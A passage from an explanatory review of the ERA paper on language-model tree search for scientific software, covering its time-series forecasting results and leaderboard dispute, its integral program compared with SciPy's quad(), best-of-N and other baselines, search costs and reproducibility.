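With a damping factor of 0.9, the trend rises by 2 × 0.9 on the first day, 2 × 0.9² on the second and 2 × 0.9³ on the third, or 4.9 in total. The correction for recent errors also shrinks by a tenth each day, to 4 × 0.9³ = 2.9 on the third day.

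| Part | Contribution |
|---|---|
| Base level | 100 |
| Trend | 10 + 4.9 = 14.9 |
| Saturday | 20 |
| Public holiday | −15 |
| Recent errors | 2.9 |
| **Forecast** | **122.8** |

Damping makes little difference here, since an undamped trend would have risen by 6 instead of 4.9. But over 30 days the undamped trend would rise by 60, while the damped one can never rise by more than 18.

If the shop sold 126 last Saturday, the seasonal naive forecast for this Saturday is 126. If the shop sells 118 this Saturday, the library's forecast is off by 4.8 and the naive forecast by 8, so the library's error is 0.6 times the naive error.

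The library's score of 0.734 is in some ways more impressive than the first-place result. The library beat all 12 leaderboard entries that were not foundation models, and its error was 24% lower than that of Auto-ARIMA, the best classical method. Its forecasts are also easy to check because a user can see how much each step added.

The design is less original. Prophet, a popular forecasting package that Facebook released in 2017, also adds together a trend, seasonal cycles and holiday effects. ERA's version differs in its details and in having a set of configurations to choose from.

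It is also unclear how well the library would do on other data. ERA developed it on the same 97 tasks the team tested it on, although the test periods came later. The published holiday settings cover the United States, Germany, China, Britain, Canada and Australia, so a shop in Brazil would have to change them. A fair test of a general-purpose library would use datasets outside GIFT-Eval.

### How people steered the search

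Aygün and colleagues describe ERA reaching 0.734 in three stages, with people changing the set-up between them. The last column shows roughly where each version would have ranked on the May leaderboard without ERA's other entry.

| Stage | Change | MASE | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| First search | Basic packages only | 0.82 | 14th |
| Second search | Ten configurations allowed, with advice to use the holidays package | 0.77 | 7th |
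| Third search, 500 nodes | Refinement, with the configurations cut to eight | 0.734 | 5th |

The advice about holidays came from people and was introduced together with the larger number of configurations, so we can't tell how much each helped. Holidays probably don't explain the whole improvement from 0.82 to 0.77, because they can't affect yearly data and should matter little for many other series. If they helped on only a third of the tasks, they would have had to cut the error on those by about 17% to explain all of it.

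The results section of the 2025 preprint mentions the holiday feature but not the advice, so readers could think ERA added the feature without human help. The later account is more informative because it describes a realistic way to use ERA, in which a person looks at the results, suggests something the search missed and runs the search again.

The final 0.734 is a test score. If the earlier 0.82 and 0.77 were also test scores, the team knew how the library was doing on the test data when it planned the next search. Two such decisions are unlikely to have made the final result look much better than it should, but using validation scores would have been safer.

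### The dispute over the leaderboard

The leaderboard was almost four months old when the team posted its preprint, whose abstract listed time series forecasting among the fields where ERA had produced state-of-the-art software. In the *Peer Review File*, Referee 1 called this claim false. The comparison left out newer models such as TiRex, Toto and TimeCopilot, which also uses a language model as an agent. It also scored only single-number forecasts, although probabilistic scores are standard in the field.

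The team replied in February 2026 that a fixed date was the most rigorous choice, because the benchmark had changed after the team's experiments ended. The organisers corrected the data and scoring on 24 July 2025 and changed the leaderboard's categories in August. The team also said that test data had leaked into the training of many foundation models, and that repeating the searches with a newer Gemini model could create the same problem for ERA.

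These are good reasons to keep the May comparison, but they don't support calling the result state of the art in 2026. Leakage is even a reason to use a later version of the leaderboard. According to the benchmark's change log, *gift eval*, the leaderboard has had a column for test-data leakage since 5 August 2025, so the team could have compared ERA with only the models that had not seen the test data.

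The missing probabilistic score is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which grades a whole range of possible outcomes and their probabilities. If *y* is the actual value, and *X* and *X′* are two independent draws from the forecast, then

CRPS = average |*X* − *y*| − ½ × average |*X* − *X′*|

and lower is better. Suppose tomorrow's sales will be either 80 or 120, with equal probability. A forecast of exactly 100 will be wrong by 20 either way, and its CRPS is 20. A forecast that gives each outcome a probability of one half has a CRPS of 10. The second forecast is also more useful to a shopkeeper deciding how much to stock.

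The team answered that MASE was the leaderboard's main ranking measure at the time, that ERA's programs produced only single-value forecasts, and that probabilistic forecasts would need a new and expensive search. It added that the current leaderboard has nearly the same order whether ranked by CRPS or MASE.

The point about the resources needed for a new search is fair, but the other arguments are weaker. According to the change log, the ranking by MASE was added later and modelled on an existing ranking by CRPS. The similarity between the two rankings is also weak evidence about ERA, because a program that outputs one number would do worse on CRPS than a probabilistic model with the same MASE. ERA can write probabilistic forecasters, since its COVID-19 programs had to predict 23 quantiles for each week.

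Referee 1 was not persuaded and recommended against publication, partly for this reason. The team agreed in its April reply to remove the claim. In the revised abstract, the team still describes ERA's software as state of the art for satellite images, zebrafish brain activity and integrals, but for time series it claims only that ERA produced "a novel rule-based construction". The paper's page on Google's research website still had the old abstract in June 2026.

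The new wording is much better, though "novel" is generous for a design so similar to Prophet. The team also proposed a sentence saying its library "remains one of the very few models on the leaderboard" that is not a foundation model. This is wrong because the team had chosen not to submit the library to the live leaderboard, and because 12 of the 30 other entries in May 2025 were not foundation models either.

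### Newer forecasters

ERA's lead on GIFT-Eval may have lasted only weeks. TiRex came out in the same month as the leaderboard the team used, and outperformed TimesFM, TabPFN-TS and Chronos-Bolt. ERA was about 1% ahead of TimesFM 2.0, so a modest improvement on TimesFM 2.0 would have been enough to pass ERA.

The most recent leader on record is *RacineCast-1*, from Racine.ai. Its developers report that it ranked first on both MASE and a probabilistic score when they added it to the leaderboard of 7 July 2026. It takes a weighted average of the forecasts from four public foundation models and has no forecasting model of its own. Two versions of Toto 2.0 together get 75% of the weight, TiRex-2 gets 20% and Chronos-2 gets 5%. Earlier versions of Toto and TiRex were among the models Referee 1 had wanted in the comparison.

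In April 2026, the team wrote that ERA's separate programs "might still be" state of the art. That seems unlikely after a year of new foundation models, but nobody has published a direct comparison. The team could make one without another search by running the existing programs on the corrected data and submitting the forecasts.

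## How did ERA solve integrals that a standard library gets wrong?

Every problem in this task has an exact answer, whereas the other tasks are predictions from data, as Referee 1 noted in the *Peer Review File*. ERA started from quad(), a common Python function for computing integrals, and produced a program that came within 3% of the right answer on 17 of 19 held-out integrals. The team counts quad() as wrong on all 19, but it had picked the integrals for that reason. The program's method also closely resembles one from 1956, so the result shows that ERA can find and assemble a known method, but not that it can outdo a specialist.

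### How quad() can be confidently wrong

The integral of a function is the area under its curve, with area below the axis counted as negative. A computer can estimate it with a weighted sum of the function's values at a limited number of points. *Gaussian quadrature* chooses the points and weights so that the estimate is exact for polynomials up to a high degree, so it works very well on smooth curves.

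quad() belongs to SciPy, a Python library for scientific computing, and runs on QUADPACK, a collection of Fortran routines from the 1980s. It applies two rules of different accuracy to the same stretch of the curve and bases its error estimate on how much they disagree. It then halves the stretch with the largest error and repeats. The user gets back two numbers, as the course notes *Integration & Quadrature* demonstrate: the integral and an estimate of the absolute error.

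The error estimate uses the same points as the integral, so it misses any feature of the function that those points miss. If a routine samples sin²(πx) only at whole numbers, every value is 0, so both rules give an area of 0 and the estimated error is also 0, although the true area is positive. QUADPACK spaces its points unevenly, which makes this coincidence unlikely, but if a function oscillates many times between neighbouring points, the integral and its error estimate can still both be wrong.

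An infinite range makes this much worse. quad() substitutes x = (1 − t)/t, which compresses the range from 0 to infinity into 0 to 1. This works well for a function that decays smoothly, but sin(x) goes through about 8 full waves between t = 0.02 and t = 0.01, about 80 between t = 0.002 and t = 0.001, and infinitely many before t reaches 0. The substitution also multiplies the function by 1/t², so the waves of sin(x)/x get taller as they get narrower.

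### The test set and the score

The integrals come from Gradshteyn and Ryzhik's standard reference book of integrals and their exact formulas. Gemini converted the entries into code and chose random values for constants such as *a* and *b*. Aygün and colleagues checked the results by hand, which they say limited the size of the set.

They then ran quad() on each integral and dropped those where its answer was right to within its own error estimate, or where that estimate was more than 2% of the answer. The remaining 38 integrals all oscillate and have an infinite upper limit. On each of them, quad() gave a wrong answer but reported a small error estimate. This kind of failure is worth targeting because users are least likely to notice it.

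ERA scored each answer as follows:

score = −ln(1 + |answer − true value| / |true value|)

An exact answer scores 0, an answer that is 3% off scores −0.03, and one that is a million times too large scores about −13.8. The logarithm keeps one very wrong answer from outweighing the rest, but the formula barely rewards precision. Improving an answer from 1% error to eight correct digits raises the score by only 0.01, while correcting one with 100% error raises it by 0.69.

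The search was therefore under little pressure to reduce errors below a few percent, and 3% is a loose standard for numerical integration. By default, quad() has an error tolerance of around 0.00000001. A user who needs an integral as a step in a longer calculation would usually want far more than two correct digits.

The scores in the published search tree appear to be totals over the 19 search integrals, because many of them differ by 0.69, the amount a program loses when one more answer is off by 100%. The winning program's total was −0.85. If that loss were spread evenly over the integrals, each answer would be off by about 4.6%, and if it all came from one integral, that answer would be off by 134%. Either way, the winner missed the 3% standard on at least one of the integrals ERA used to develop it.

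### Cutting the range into segments

The winning program first calls quad() on the whole integral. If quad() crashes, returns something that isn't a finite number or reports a large error, the program does the following:

1. It cuts the infinite range into finite segments, each of which can be longer than the last.
2. It calls quad() on each segment.
3. It adds up the areas of the segments one at a time, which gives a series of running totals.
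4. It applies *Euler's transformation*, which estimates where the totals are heading by averaging them repeatedly.

The first two steps help because a short segment contains only a few waves, which quad() can sample properly. *Numerical integration (quadrature)*, the manual for the high-precision Python library mpmath, gives a simpler example where splitting helps. The curve |sin(x)| has a sharp corner at π, and integrating across it gives a poor result unless the range is split there.

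The integral of sin(x)/x from 0 to infinity, which is exactly π/2, or about 1.571, shows why the averaging helps. Segments of length π each contain one hump of the curve, alternately above and below the axis. The first hump adds 1.852, the second subtracts 0.434, and the third adds 0.257, so the running totals alternate between too high and too low. They settle slowly because later humps shrink only gradually, and after five segments the total is still 4% too high.

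When one total is too high and the next is too low, their average is usually closer to the true value than either. The averages also alternate between too high and too low, so averaging them again improves the estimate further. In the table, the first column lists the totals, and each number in the later columns is the average of the number to its left and the one directly below that.

| Segments | Running total | First average | Second | Third | Fourth |
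|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.852 | 1.635 | 1.591 | 1.578 | **1.573** |
| 2 | 1.418 | 1.546 | 1.565 | 1.569 | |
| 3 | 1.675 | 1.583 | 1.573 | | |
| 4 | 1.492 | 1.563 | | | |
| 5 | 1.634 | | | | |

The final value is 0.17% off. Without averaging, getting that close would take about 120 segments. With ten segments and the same averaging, the result is 1.57083, which is 0.002% off.

The four rounds amount to a single weighted average of the five totals, with weights of 1, 4, 6, 4 and 1, divided by 16. This works so well only because the errors alternate in sign. If they were independent and of similar size, the same weights would cut the typical error by only about half.

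Many of the 38 integrals are harder to handle than sin(x)/x. The waves of sin(x²), one of the search integrands, get narrower as x grows, so segments of equal length contain more and more waves and their areas don't alternate regularly. Another, an even power of cos(x) divided by *a*² + x², is never negative. Its running totals only rise, so averaging them gives a worse estimate than taking the latest total. Longer segments work better there because each covers more of the remaining tail, but quad() then has to integrate more waves per segment. The program has to balance these demands with no advance information about the kind of function it will get.

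### How the search got there

According to the labels on the published search tree, ERA's early rewrites already used Euler's transformation, but much of the early progress came from mapping the infinite range to a finite one. At node 161, ERA adopted the substitution x = tan(θ), and the best score rose from −5.75 to −4.3. This substitution has the same weakness as the one quad() uses, because it crowds infinitely many waves into the end of the range. At node 411, ERA removed what was labeled "problematic integral transformations" and prioritized Euler's transformation.

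The late jump of about 1.2 at node 687 came with stronger attempts to use quad() and changes to how the program decides that the averages have converged. Correcting a single answer that was 230% off would produce the same gain, so the jump may have come from only one or two integrals.

### How good a test are the held-out integrals?

The held-out integrals are fairly similar to the ones in the search. The integral of (cos(a) − cos(anx)) sin(mx)/x appears in the search half as entry 478.036 and in the held-out half as entry 505.023. The team chose the constants at random, so the two copies probably have different answers, and a program that had memorised one answer would fail on the other copy. But a method that ERA had adjusted to suit the first copy would have an advantage on the second. Two other integrals, one in each half, differ only in whether cos²(2x) or sin²(2x) is under a square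 root.

The held-out half therefore tests whether the program works on more integrals of the same families. In a Fortran forum thread, *AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software*, one user wondered how the program would behave on integrals outside the training set, but called this scepticism "probably unjust". The program succeeded on 17 of the 19 held-out integrals, which is reasonable evidence that it works on others from the same book, although with so few cases, a 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 67% to 99%. The result is weaker evidence about functions that arise in a laboratory's own calculations.

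There is also a mathematical problem with two of the held-out integrals, which have no value in the ordinary sense. They are the integrals from 0 to infinity of x cos(ax²) cos(2bx), entry 446.045, and of x sin(2bx) cos(ax²), entry 494.006. An integral to infinity is defined as the value that the area up to some point X approaches as X grows. In the simplest case of the first one, with *a* = 1 and *b* = 0, that area is

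∫₀^X x cos(x²) dx = sin(X²) / 2

which swings between −0.5 and 0.5 forever. The waves get narrower as x grows, but the factor of x makes them taller at the same rate, so the humps never shrink in area.

The same thing happens when *b* is not 0. Integration by parts splits the area for entry 494.006 into two terms:

∫₀^X x sin(2bx) cos(ax²) dx = sin(aX²) sin(2bX) / (2a) − (b/a) ∫₀^X sin(ax²) cos(2bx) dx

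The second term settles down, but the first keeps oscillating.

Averaging can still give these integrals a value. If we stop the area under x cos(x²) at each peak and trough of sin(X²), the running totals are 0.5, −0.5, 0.5, −0.5 and so on, and their average is 0. In the same way, averaging out the oscillating term for entry 494.006 leaves

−(b/a) ∫₀^∞ sin(ax²) cos(2bx) dx = −(b/2a) √(π/2a) × [cos(b²/a) − sin(b²/a)]

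The integral on the left is one of the search integrals, entry 445.017. For entry 446.045, averaging leaves (b/a) times the integral of sin(ax²) sin(2bx), which also converges.

A common convention allows these averaged values. Differentiating the known formula for the integral of cos(ax²) cos(2bx) with respect to *b* also gives the value for 494.006, which may be why a table would include it. But quad() does not follow this convention, and it is unfair to count its answers as errors when the integral has no ordinary value. Excluding the two divergent integrals leaves 17 held-out integrals. ERA's program solved all 17 if the two it missed are the divergent ones, and 15 if it matched the table on both.

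### When does the program stop trusting quad()?

The description of the winning program seems to conflict with how the team chose the integrals. The team chose only integrals for which quad() reported an error of 2% or less, but the program keeps quad()'s answer unless the reported error is large. If "large" meant more than 2%, and the program called quad() with the usual settings, it would return the same wrong answer as quad() every time.

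One explanation is a much stricter cutoff. Since quad()'s normal target is accuracy to about eight decimal places, a program could reasonably reject an answer with a reported error of even 0.1%. Another is that ERA changed quad()'s settings. The labels on the search tree include "Maximized `quad` limits and tightened tolerances", so quad() could divide the range into more pieces and had a smaller target error. Extra pieces can change both the answer and the reported error. They can also make the answer correct, and if that happened here, some of the 17 successes came from better quad() settings rather than Euler's transformation.

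Google Research has published the winning program, so anyone could check this by adding a line that records which step produced each answer. Running ordinary quad() with the winner's settings on the 19 held-out integrals would take minutes and would show how much the segments and the averaging contribute.

The answer also affects the claim by Aygün and colleagues that the program could be a "drop-in replacement" for quad(). They reason that because the program tries quad() first, it must be as accurate on ordinary integrals. That holds if the program calls quad() with its normal settings and rarely overrides a good answer. But a late rewrite relaxed quad()'s tolerance, which could make ordinary answers less precise. And if quad() is wrong but reports an estimated error below the cutoff, the program will return the wrong answer without warning. Before replacing quad() in existing code, a user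 should test the program on a large set of integrals that quad() gets right.

### Was quad() the right expert baseline?

quad()'s score of 0 out of 19 tells us nothing about how often it fails, because the team had removed every integral that it got right. Almost any other reasonable method would look good against it on this set. The two programs also had to meet different standards. quad() counted as wrong if its error was larger than it reported, whereas ERA's program passed if it was within 3%. If quad() reported an error of 0.1% and was actually 1% off, it failed under the first standard but would have passed under the second.

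An expert would not use plain quad() for these integrals. In 1956, I. M. Longman published a method that cuts an oscillating function at its zeros, integrates each piece and applies Euler's transformation to the resulting series. ERA's fallback method is very similar. The main difference is that its cuts don't have to fall on the zeros, which makes the program easier to use but can break the alternation in sign that the averaging requires.

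QUADPACK also has a routine for such cases, called QAWF. It integrates a function multiplied by sin(ωx) or cos(ωx) over an infinite range by splitting the range into segments that fit the frequency ω and extrapolating from the running totals. SciPy users can call it through quad() itself by specifying sine or cosine and the frequency. Several of the 38 integrals need only a little rewriting before QAWF can be used. For example, a product of sin(ax) and cos(bx) equals half the sum of two sine waves, with frequencies a + b and a − b, so two calls are enough. QAWF is a poor fit for others, such as those with a² cos²(x) + b² sin²(x) in the denominator, because they contain many frequencies.

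mpmath's quadosc function is more flexible. The user supplies a frequency, a period or a rule for finding the zeros, and quadosc integrates between zeros and extrapolates the sum. For sin(x²), the zeros are at the square roots of the multiples of π, so the rule is one line of code.

One advantage of ERA's program over these tools is that it needs no information about the oscillation. A scientist whose function comes from a long simulation may not know its frequency or zeros, or even that quad() is failing. Plain quad() is a fair baseline for that user because they would otherwise use it.

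Aygün and colleagues compare ERA's program only with quad(), although they acknowledge that standard techniques exist for these problems. quad() is not a fair baseline for the abstract's claim that ERA produced "expert-level software" for integrals. The user who started the Fortran forum thread suggested checking the QUADPACK failures and trying other Fortran libraries on the same integrals. Adding QAWF and quadosc to that test, with a specialist choosing the settings and a stricter limit than 3%, would show whether ERA's program is as good as the tools an expert would choose.

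## Does the search add anything to asking the model many times?

A language model can often write a decent scientific program at the first attempt, so ERA's results might come more from the model than from the search. The usual control is *best-of-N*, in which the model writes N independent programs and the experimenter keeps the best one. ERA beat this control in most of the team's tests. On the single-cell task, however, its advantage was small, and it lost when the model was GPT-5.

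Independent attempts have sharply diminishing returns. If the scores of a model's programs follow a bell curve, the best of 128 is on average about 2.6 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 1,000 is about 3.2 above it. Writing eight times as many programs gains only about 0.6 of a standard deviation. Rewriting earlier programs can avoid this limit, because each attempt starts from a program that already works, and the model sees its score and logs. However, later programs may keep a poor design from earlier ones.

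### The Kaggle contests

The team developed ERA on 16 of Kaggle's "playground" contests from 2023. These are practice contests with fairly simple data and tasks such as predicting house prices, the ages of crabs or the yield of wild blueberries. Thousands of people have entered them, so the team could measure ERA by its average percentile rank among human entrants across the 16 contests. Aygün and colleagues report that ERA substantially beat both a single model call and the best result from 1,000 calls. It also beat AIDE, an earlier system for writing machine-learning programs.

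This is weaker evidence than it looks because several team members spent six months tuning ERA to score well on Kaggle contests, according to the team's replies in the *Peer Review File*. Best-of-1,000 has almost nothing to tune, and the team doesn't report a similar effort for AIDE. Contests not used for tuning would have made a fairer test.

The ranks also come from Kaggle's public leaderboard. In a live contest, Kaggle decides the winners on a separate part of the test data, partly because people who submit many entries can do well on the public part by luck. The team scored programs by submitting them to Kaggle, so ERA and best-of-1,000 could both benefit from this kind of luck. That makes ERA's rank among humans less reliable, but it matters less when comparing ERA with best-of-1,000.

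Aygün and colleagues attribute ERA's lead over AIDE to its diverse tree of programs, which lets it go back when one line of rewrites stalls. But AIDE also uses a tree. *AutoAssumption* (2026) describes it as drafting, improving or debugging one program at each step, and *FML-bench* (2026) adds that it can start from several drafts. The difference might be in how the two systems choose the next program, but the team doesn't report a test that changed only that.

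Referee 1 called AIDE outdated and suggested three newer systems: AutoKaggle, MLZero and Agent K. The team replied that AutoKaggle and MLZero had weaker results than ERA, but that Agent K's results were impressive and qualitatively similar to ERA's. It left a detailed comparison for later.

Adding either of two kinds of advice to ERA's plain prompt improved its rank further. One was a set of general tips for winning Kaggle contests, and the other was an instruction to write its own gradient-boosting library instead of using an existing one. But the same advice might also help a model that writes independent programs.

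Referee 5 therefore asked for a best-of-N control with expert advice. The team replied that it had compared search with best-of-N extensively, with and without advice, and that search was significantly better, but it gave no figures.

### Five models on the single-cell task

The team added a comparison on scientific tasks in April 2026, after discussing the matter with the journal's editor. These are the single-cell results, with the models in order of their best-of-N scores:

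| Model | Best-of-N | ERA | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Medium | 0.6129 | 0.6332 | +0.0203 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.6306 | 0.6552 | +0.0246 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.6461 | 0.6641 | +0.0180 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.6502 | 0.6575 | +0.0073 |
| GPT-5 | 0.6740 | 0.6671 | −0.0069 |

Each score is the best of three experiments, and Aygün and colleagues say that results typically vary by about 0.01 between experiments. If 0.01 is the standard deviation, the difference between two best-of-three scores would have a standard deviation of about 0.011 from chance alone. The gains for Mistral Medium and Gemini 2.5 Flash are about twice that, so they are probably real. The differences for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 could easily be due to chance, especially as GPT-5 varied more than the other models. The average gain over all five models is 0.013, about 2.7 times its standard error, which is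 fairly good evidence that search helps on this task.

ERA did better with four of the five models while writing about an eighth as many programs, which makes its wins more convincing. Each ERA search had 128 nodes, while the best-of-N control had 1,000 programs, according to the table's caption. A longer search might also have reversed the GPT-5 result. The imbalance seems to favour best-of-N, though this still isn't the equal-cost comparison that Referee 5 wanted.

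The choice of model mattered at least as much as the search. GPT-5 without search scored higher than any model with search. But Gemini 2.5 Flash with search beat the much newer Gemini 3.1 Pro without it, so search can make up for using an older model.

ERA's gain was smallest for the models that did best without it. Luck accounts for part of this pattern, because a lucky best-of-N score raises a model's rank without ERA and also shrinks its gain. But the best-of-N scores differ by up to 0.061, far more than luck would explain. Aygün and colleagues say that GPT-5's first attempts are so good that the choice of method is unimportant here, and they expect better models to saturate other once-difficult tasks.

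Search will probably lose its value first on tasks where a model's unaided programs already score close to the best possible. It could remain useful for much longer on harder tasks such as flu forecasting, where ERA won with all five models in the same comparison and cut the error by 21% with Gemini 3.1 Pro. All five models are now well behind the best available, so someone would need to repeat the experiment with newer models to see how much of the advantage remains.

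### Is it the tree or the rewriting?

ERA differs from best-of-N in that it rewrites existing programs and uses a selection rule to choose which one to rewrite. The gains could come entirely from the rewriting. A simpler system would always rewrite the best program so far, which is close to how many people already use a language model to write code.

Referee 7 suggested using the team's existing search trees to estimate how such a system would have done. The team replied that best-of-N was the best way to think about the question. It told Referee 5 that it had also tested greedy methods, which always build on the best solution so far, but it published no results for them.

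Gupta, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness*, ran this kind of comparison on other systems. Their baseline repeatedly takes the best program so far and has the model write several new versions of it. They compared it with 30 search methods on three mathematical problems, using four language models. Every method got the same number of model calls, and they collected more than 3.1 million model outputs.

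No method was reliably best across the 12 combinations of model and problem. Methods that occasionally rewrote a program other than the best one could beat the baseline overall, as could methods with selection rules from the same family as ERA's. More complex systems often did worse than these simple changes. ERA's design is similarly simple, which counts in its favour, but an advantage on one task may not carry over to another.

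Gupta and colleagues ran the baseline 30 or 100 times for each combination because they found that a handful of runs is too few to tell a better method from a lucky one. By that standard, ERA's three runs per model are very few. However, Gupta and colleagues tested open models with at most 120 billion parameters on problems whose answers are mathematical constructions, so their results may not apply to scientific data analysis with stronger models.

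They also found that early progress predicts the final result, so a user can start several searches, stop the weak ones and give the remaining budget to the others. This would suit ERA, since only one of the three BBKNN searches found the winning combination. But it can also stop a search too early. ERA's integral program, for example, made a large improvement after a plateau of more than 270 nodes.

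Even the rewriting may add little on some problems. In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) compared ShinkaEvolve, a system that evolves programs, with best-of-N and with a method that shows the model a random selection of earlier programs that ran successfully, regardless of score. With $20 to spend on each problem, best-of-N matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of nine mathematical problems, and the random-selection method did so on six. ShinkaEvolve had only one run per problem, so these counts are rough.

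How the researchers set up the problem mattered more. On one problem, searching with the original formulation lowered the best known bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. When Gideoni and colleagues reformulated the problem, all three methods reached 0.3482, an improvement about 20 times as large. On another problem, ShinkaEvolve found the best previously reported answer in all three runs with expert hints in its prompt, but in only one of three without them. Advice had a similar effect on ERA in the Kaggle contests.

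Gideoni and colleagues also tested machine-learning competitions, where at least one of the simple methods again matched or beat a purpose-built system. On Kaggle, however, ERA beat best-of-1,000 by a large margin. The six months of tuning may explain some of the difference, but the two teams also used different contests and budgets.

### Comparisons with other systems

Several referees wanted ERA tested directly against the systems most similar to it. The most obvious is AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that also uses language models to improve programs, as measured by a score. Referee 5 asked the team to run ERA on AlphaEvolve's tasks.

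The team replied that internal tests at Google had found the performance of ERA and AlphaEvolve "largely similar". It also agreed with Referee 7 that ERA needs fewer programs, but said it wasn't ready to make a definitive statement. It published no data for either claim. The team argued that a detailed comparison was beyond the scope of the paper, whose main contribution was the scientific results and not the algorithm. This is reasonable, and it means that ERA's results don't depend on tree search being better than evolution.

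One outside comparison was much less favourable to ERA. *CVEvolve* (2026) introduces a system for processing scientific images and tests it on one task against ERA and OpenEvolve, an open-source version of AlphaEvolve. ERA ran for 300 iterations and OpenEvolve for 500, and both had stopped improving by then.

| System | Error during development | Error on held-out data |
|---|---|---|
| CVEvolve | 0.11 | 0.12 |
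| OpenEvolve | 0.20 | 0.23 |
| ERA | 0.46 | 0.50 |

This is one task, apparently with one run of ERA, and CVEvolve's own developers did the testing. Still, the gap is large. The developers suggest that CVEvolve did better because it works as an agent that can inspect the data, visualize its results and try out several designs between scores. That could explain why CVEvolve beat ERA, but not why OpenEvolve also beat ERA, since OpenEvolve and ERA both follow a fixed series of steps.

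Other groups are also moving towards agents. In *AgenticEvolve* (2026), a persistent agent runs its own experiments between formal evaluations, whereas most earlier systems write each program in a single request to the model. The ERA team had also tried agents but found that its simple loop did best overall on the Kaggle contests. Those tests used models from 2025, though, and newer models work much better as agents.

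More elaborate agents don't always score higher, though. *The Little Scientist* (2026) compares agents that follow a version of the scientific method with systems that only rewrite programs and select the best. The simpler systems got the highest held-out score on its biology task, although this was the best of several runs. OpenEvolve, one of the simpler systems, reached 0.850 by its tenth program and peaked at 0.862 after about a thousand, a gain of only 0.012.

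### What a search costs

Aygün and colleagues give the average number of tokens (the short pieces of text that a language model reads and writes) and the average running time per program. Multiplying these by the number of programs gives the approximate cost of one search:

| Search | Programs | Input tokens | Output tokens | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-cell | 500 | 8.1 million | 2.1 million | 67 GPU-hours |
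| COVID-19 | 2,000 | 19 million | 6.8 million | 40 CPU-hours |
| Satellite images | 1,000 | 7.2 million | 3.2 million | 273 GPU-hours |
| Integrals | 1,000 | 224 million | 6.1 million | 25 CPU-hours |

The input for the integrals was unusually large because the prompts contained images. The GPUs were T4s, the same slow type used to train the zebrafish programs.

Many laboratories can afford a single search, but copying the whole procedure, with its repeat searches and recombinations, takes far more computing power. The roughly 109 single-cell searches would have taken about 7,300 GPU-hours, 880 million input tokens and 230 million output tokens.

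Running the programs is the main obstacle on some tasks. A thousand integral programs need about a day on an ordinary processor, but a thousand zebrafish programs, at 192 minutes each, would take one GPU more than four months. When each test is that slow, a method that needs an eighth as many programs is very valuable, even if its final score is no higher.

Best-of-N has the advantage when time is short and computers are plentiful, because all its programs can run at once, while a search needs some results before it can choose what to rewrite. Gideoni and colleagues' simple methods took one to three hours per problem, compared with about ten for ShinkaEvolve.

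ERA must have run programs in parallel too. The single-cell search used a total of 67 hours of running time but finished in about seven, so it had nine or ten programs running at once on average. The published algorithm adds one program at a time and uses its score before choosing the next. A parallel version has to make several choices before earlier scores are in, and the methods section doesn't explain how ERA does this. The difference may have little effect on the results, but anyone trying to reproduce them would need that explanation.

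### Can other researchers reproduce the results?

In February 2026, the team responded to complaints about the missing search code by providing a reference implementation, which it told the referees "enables replication of the paper results". The referees disagreed about whether the implementation was good enough.

Referee 6 was "extremely concerned" because the code was a generic tree search of a kind freely available elsewhere. It lacked the parts that build the prompts, run and score the programs, and recombine methods, as well as the set-up for each of the six tasks. The referee asked the team to release the full system or explain which parts it had to withhold. Referee 1 also considered the results impossible to reproduce, because the code had no instructions and relied on components that weren't public.

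Referee 7 thought the code was sufficient to implement the algorithm and apply it to new problems, but had not run it and would have liked complete prompts and instructions for at least one of the paper's tasks. Referee 4 ran the basic example and found it easy, apart from a small problem with saving the output, but warned that results from a proprietary model are hard to reproduce without every prompt and setting.

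Much of this disagreement is about what the code is for. The February code was much better suited to new problems than to checking whether another single-cell search would find the same winning method. A scientist with a new problem has to write the scoring code anyway, so a short, clear version of the search may be enough. Checking the single-cell result requires the original prompts, data preparation and settings.

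In its final reply, dated 30 April, the team told Referee 1 that it had submitted a capsule with examples to Code Ocean, a service that packages code so others can run it. It also said it was starting to move that code to its public repository. The letter contains no reply to Referee 6.

The public release is more useful than the version Referee 6 described. Google Research provides the search code, a complete example that predicts California house prices, and notebooks for two of the six scientific tasks. It has also published the full search tree from one run of each task. Google has used ERA to help build a more finished tool, Computational Discovery, which Dorfman and Brenner announced in May for trusted testers only.

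Checking how reliably the search finds good programs is harder than running the published programs, because it requires many new searches and, for most of the tasks, rebuilding parts of the original setup.

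## What do these tasks share that suits them to score-driven search?

The five tasks come from unrelated fields, but before ERA started, people had already collected the data for each one and decided what a program must produce and how to grade it. As a result, the tasks share six conditions that help a score-driven search. Not all six are necessary, and having them does not guarantee success.

### What each condition does for the search

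**Known answers** let a computer grade every program. The first 33 single-cell searches produced about 16,500 programs, and an expert who spent ten minutes grading each would need well over a year. Human grades are also inconsistent. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which two committees at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, reviewed the same papers and disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. A search that kept the program with the highest of thousands of such grades would often keep a lucky program instead of a good one.

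**A graded score** gives credit for partial improvement. If a rewrite cuts a program's error on an integral from 1,000% to 100%, it gains 1.7 points on ERA's logarithmic score. If the score only counted answers within 3%, both versions would score zero, and the search would have no basis for favoring the better one.

A score that rises with each partial improvement can greatly reduce the number of attempts a search needs. Suppose a good program needs four changes in a certain order, and the model has a 1 in 50 chance of getting each one right. If it has to make all four at once, it succeeds about once in 50⁴, or 6.25 million, attempts. If each change raises the score and the search keeps it, the search needs about 50 attempts per change, or 200 in total. This advantage disappears if the changes only help in combination, because the first one then doesn't raise the score.

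A small gain also has to stand out from the random variation between runs. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* compares AI models on training a small image classifier as fast as possible and scores each solution over 200 runs. Averaging that many runs cuts the random error by a factor of about 14, but is only practical when each run is short.

**Short trials** matter because a search requires hundreds of them, and the choice of what to rewrite next depends on earlier results. Running a week-long laboratory experiment 500 times in succession would take almost ten years.

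**A fixed form of input and output** lets the same scoring code evaluate every program, whatever method it uses. In the single-cell task, each program defines a function that takes a table of counts with batch labels and returns the integrated data. The fixed form also prevents a program from solving a different problem, because output of the wrong kind gets no valid score.

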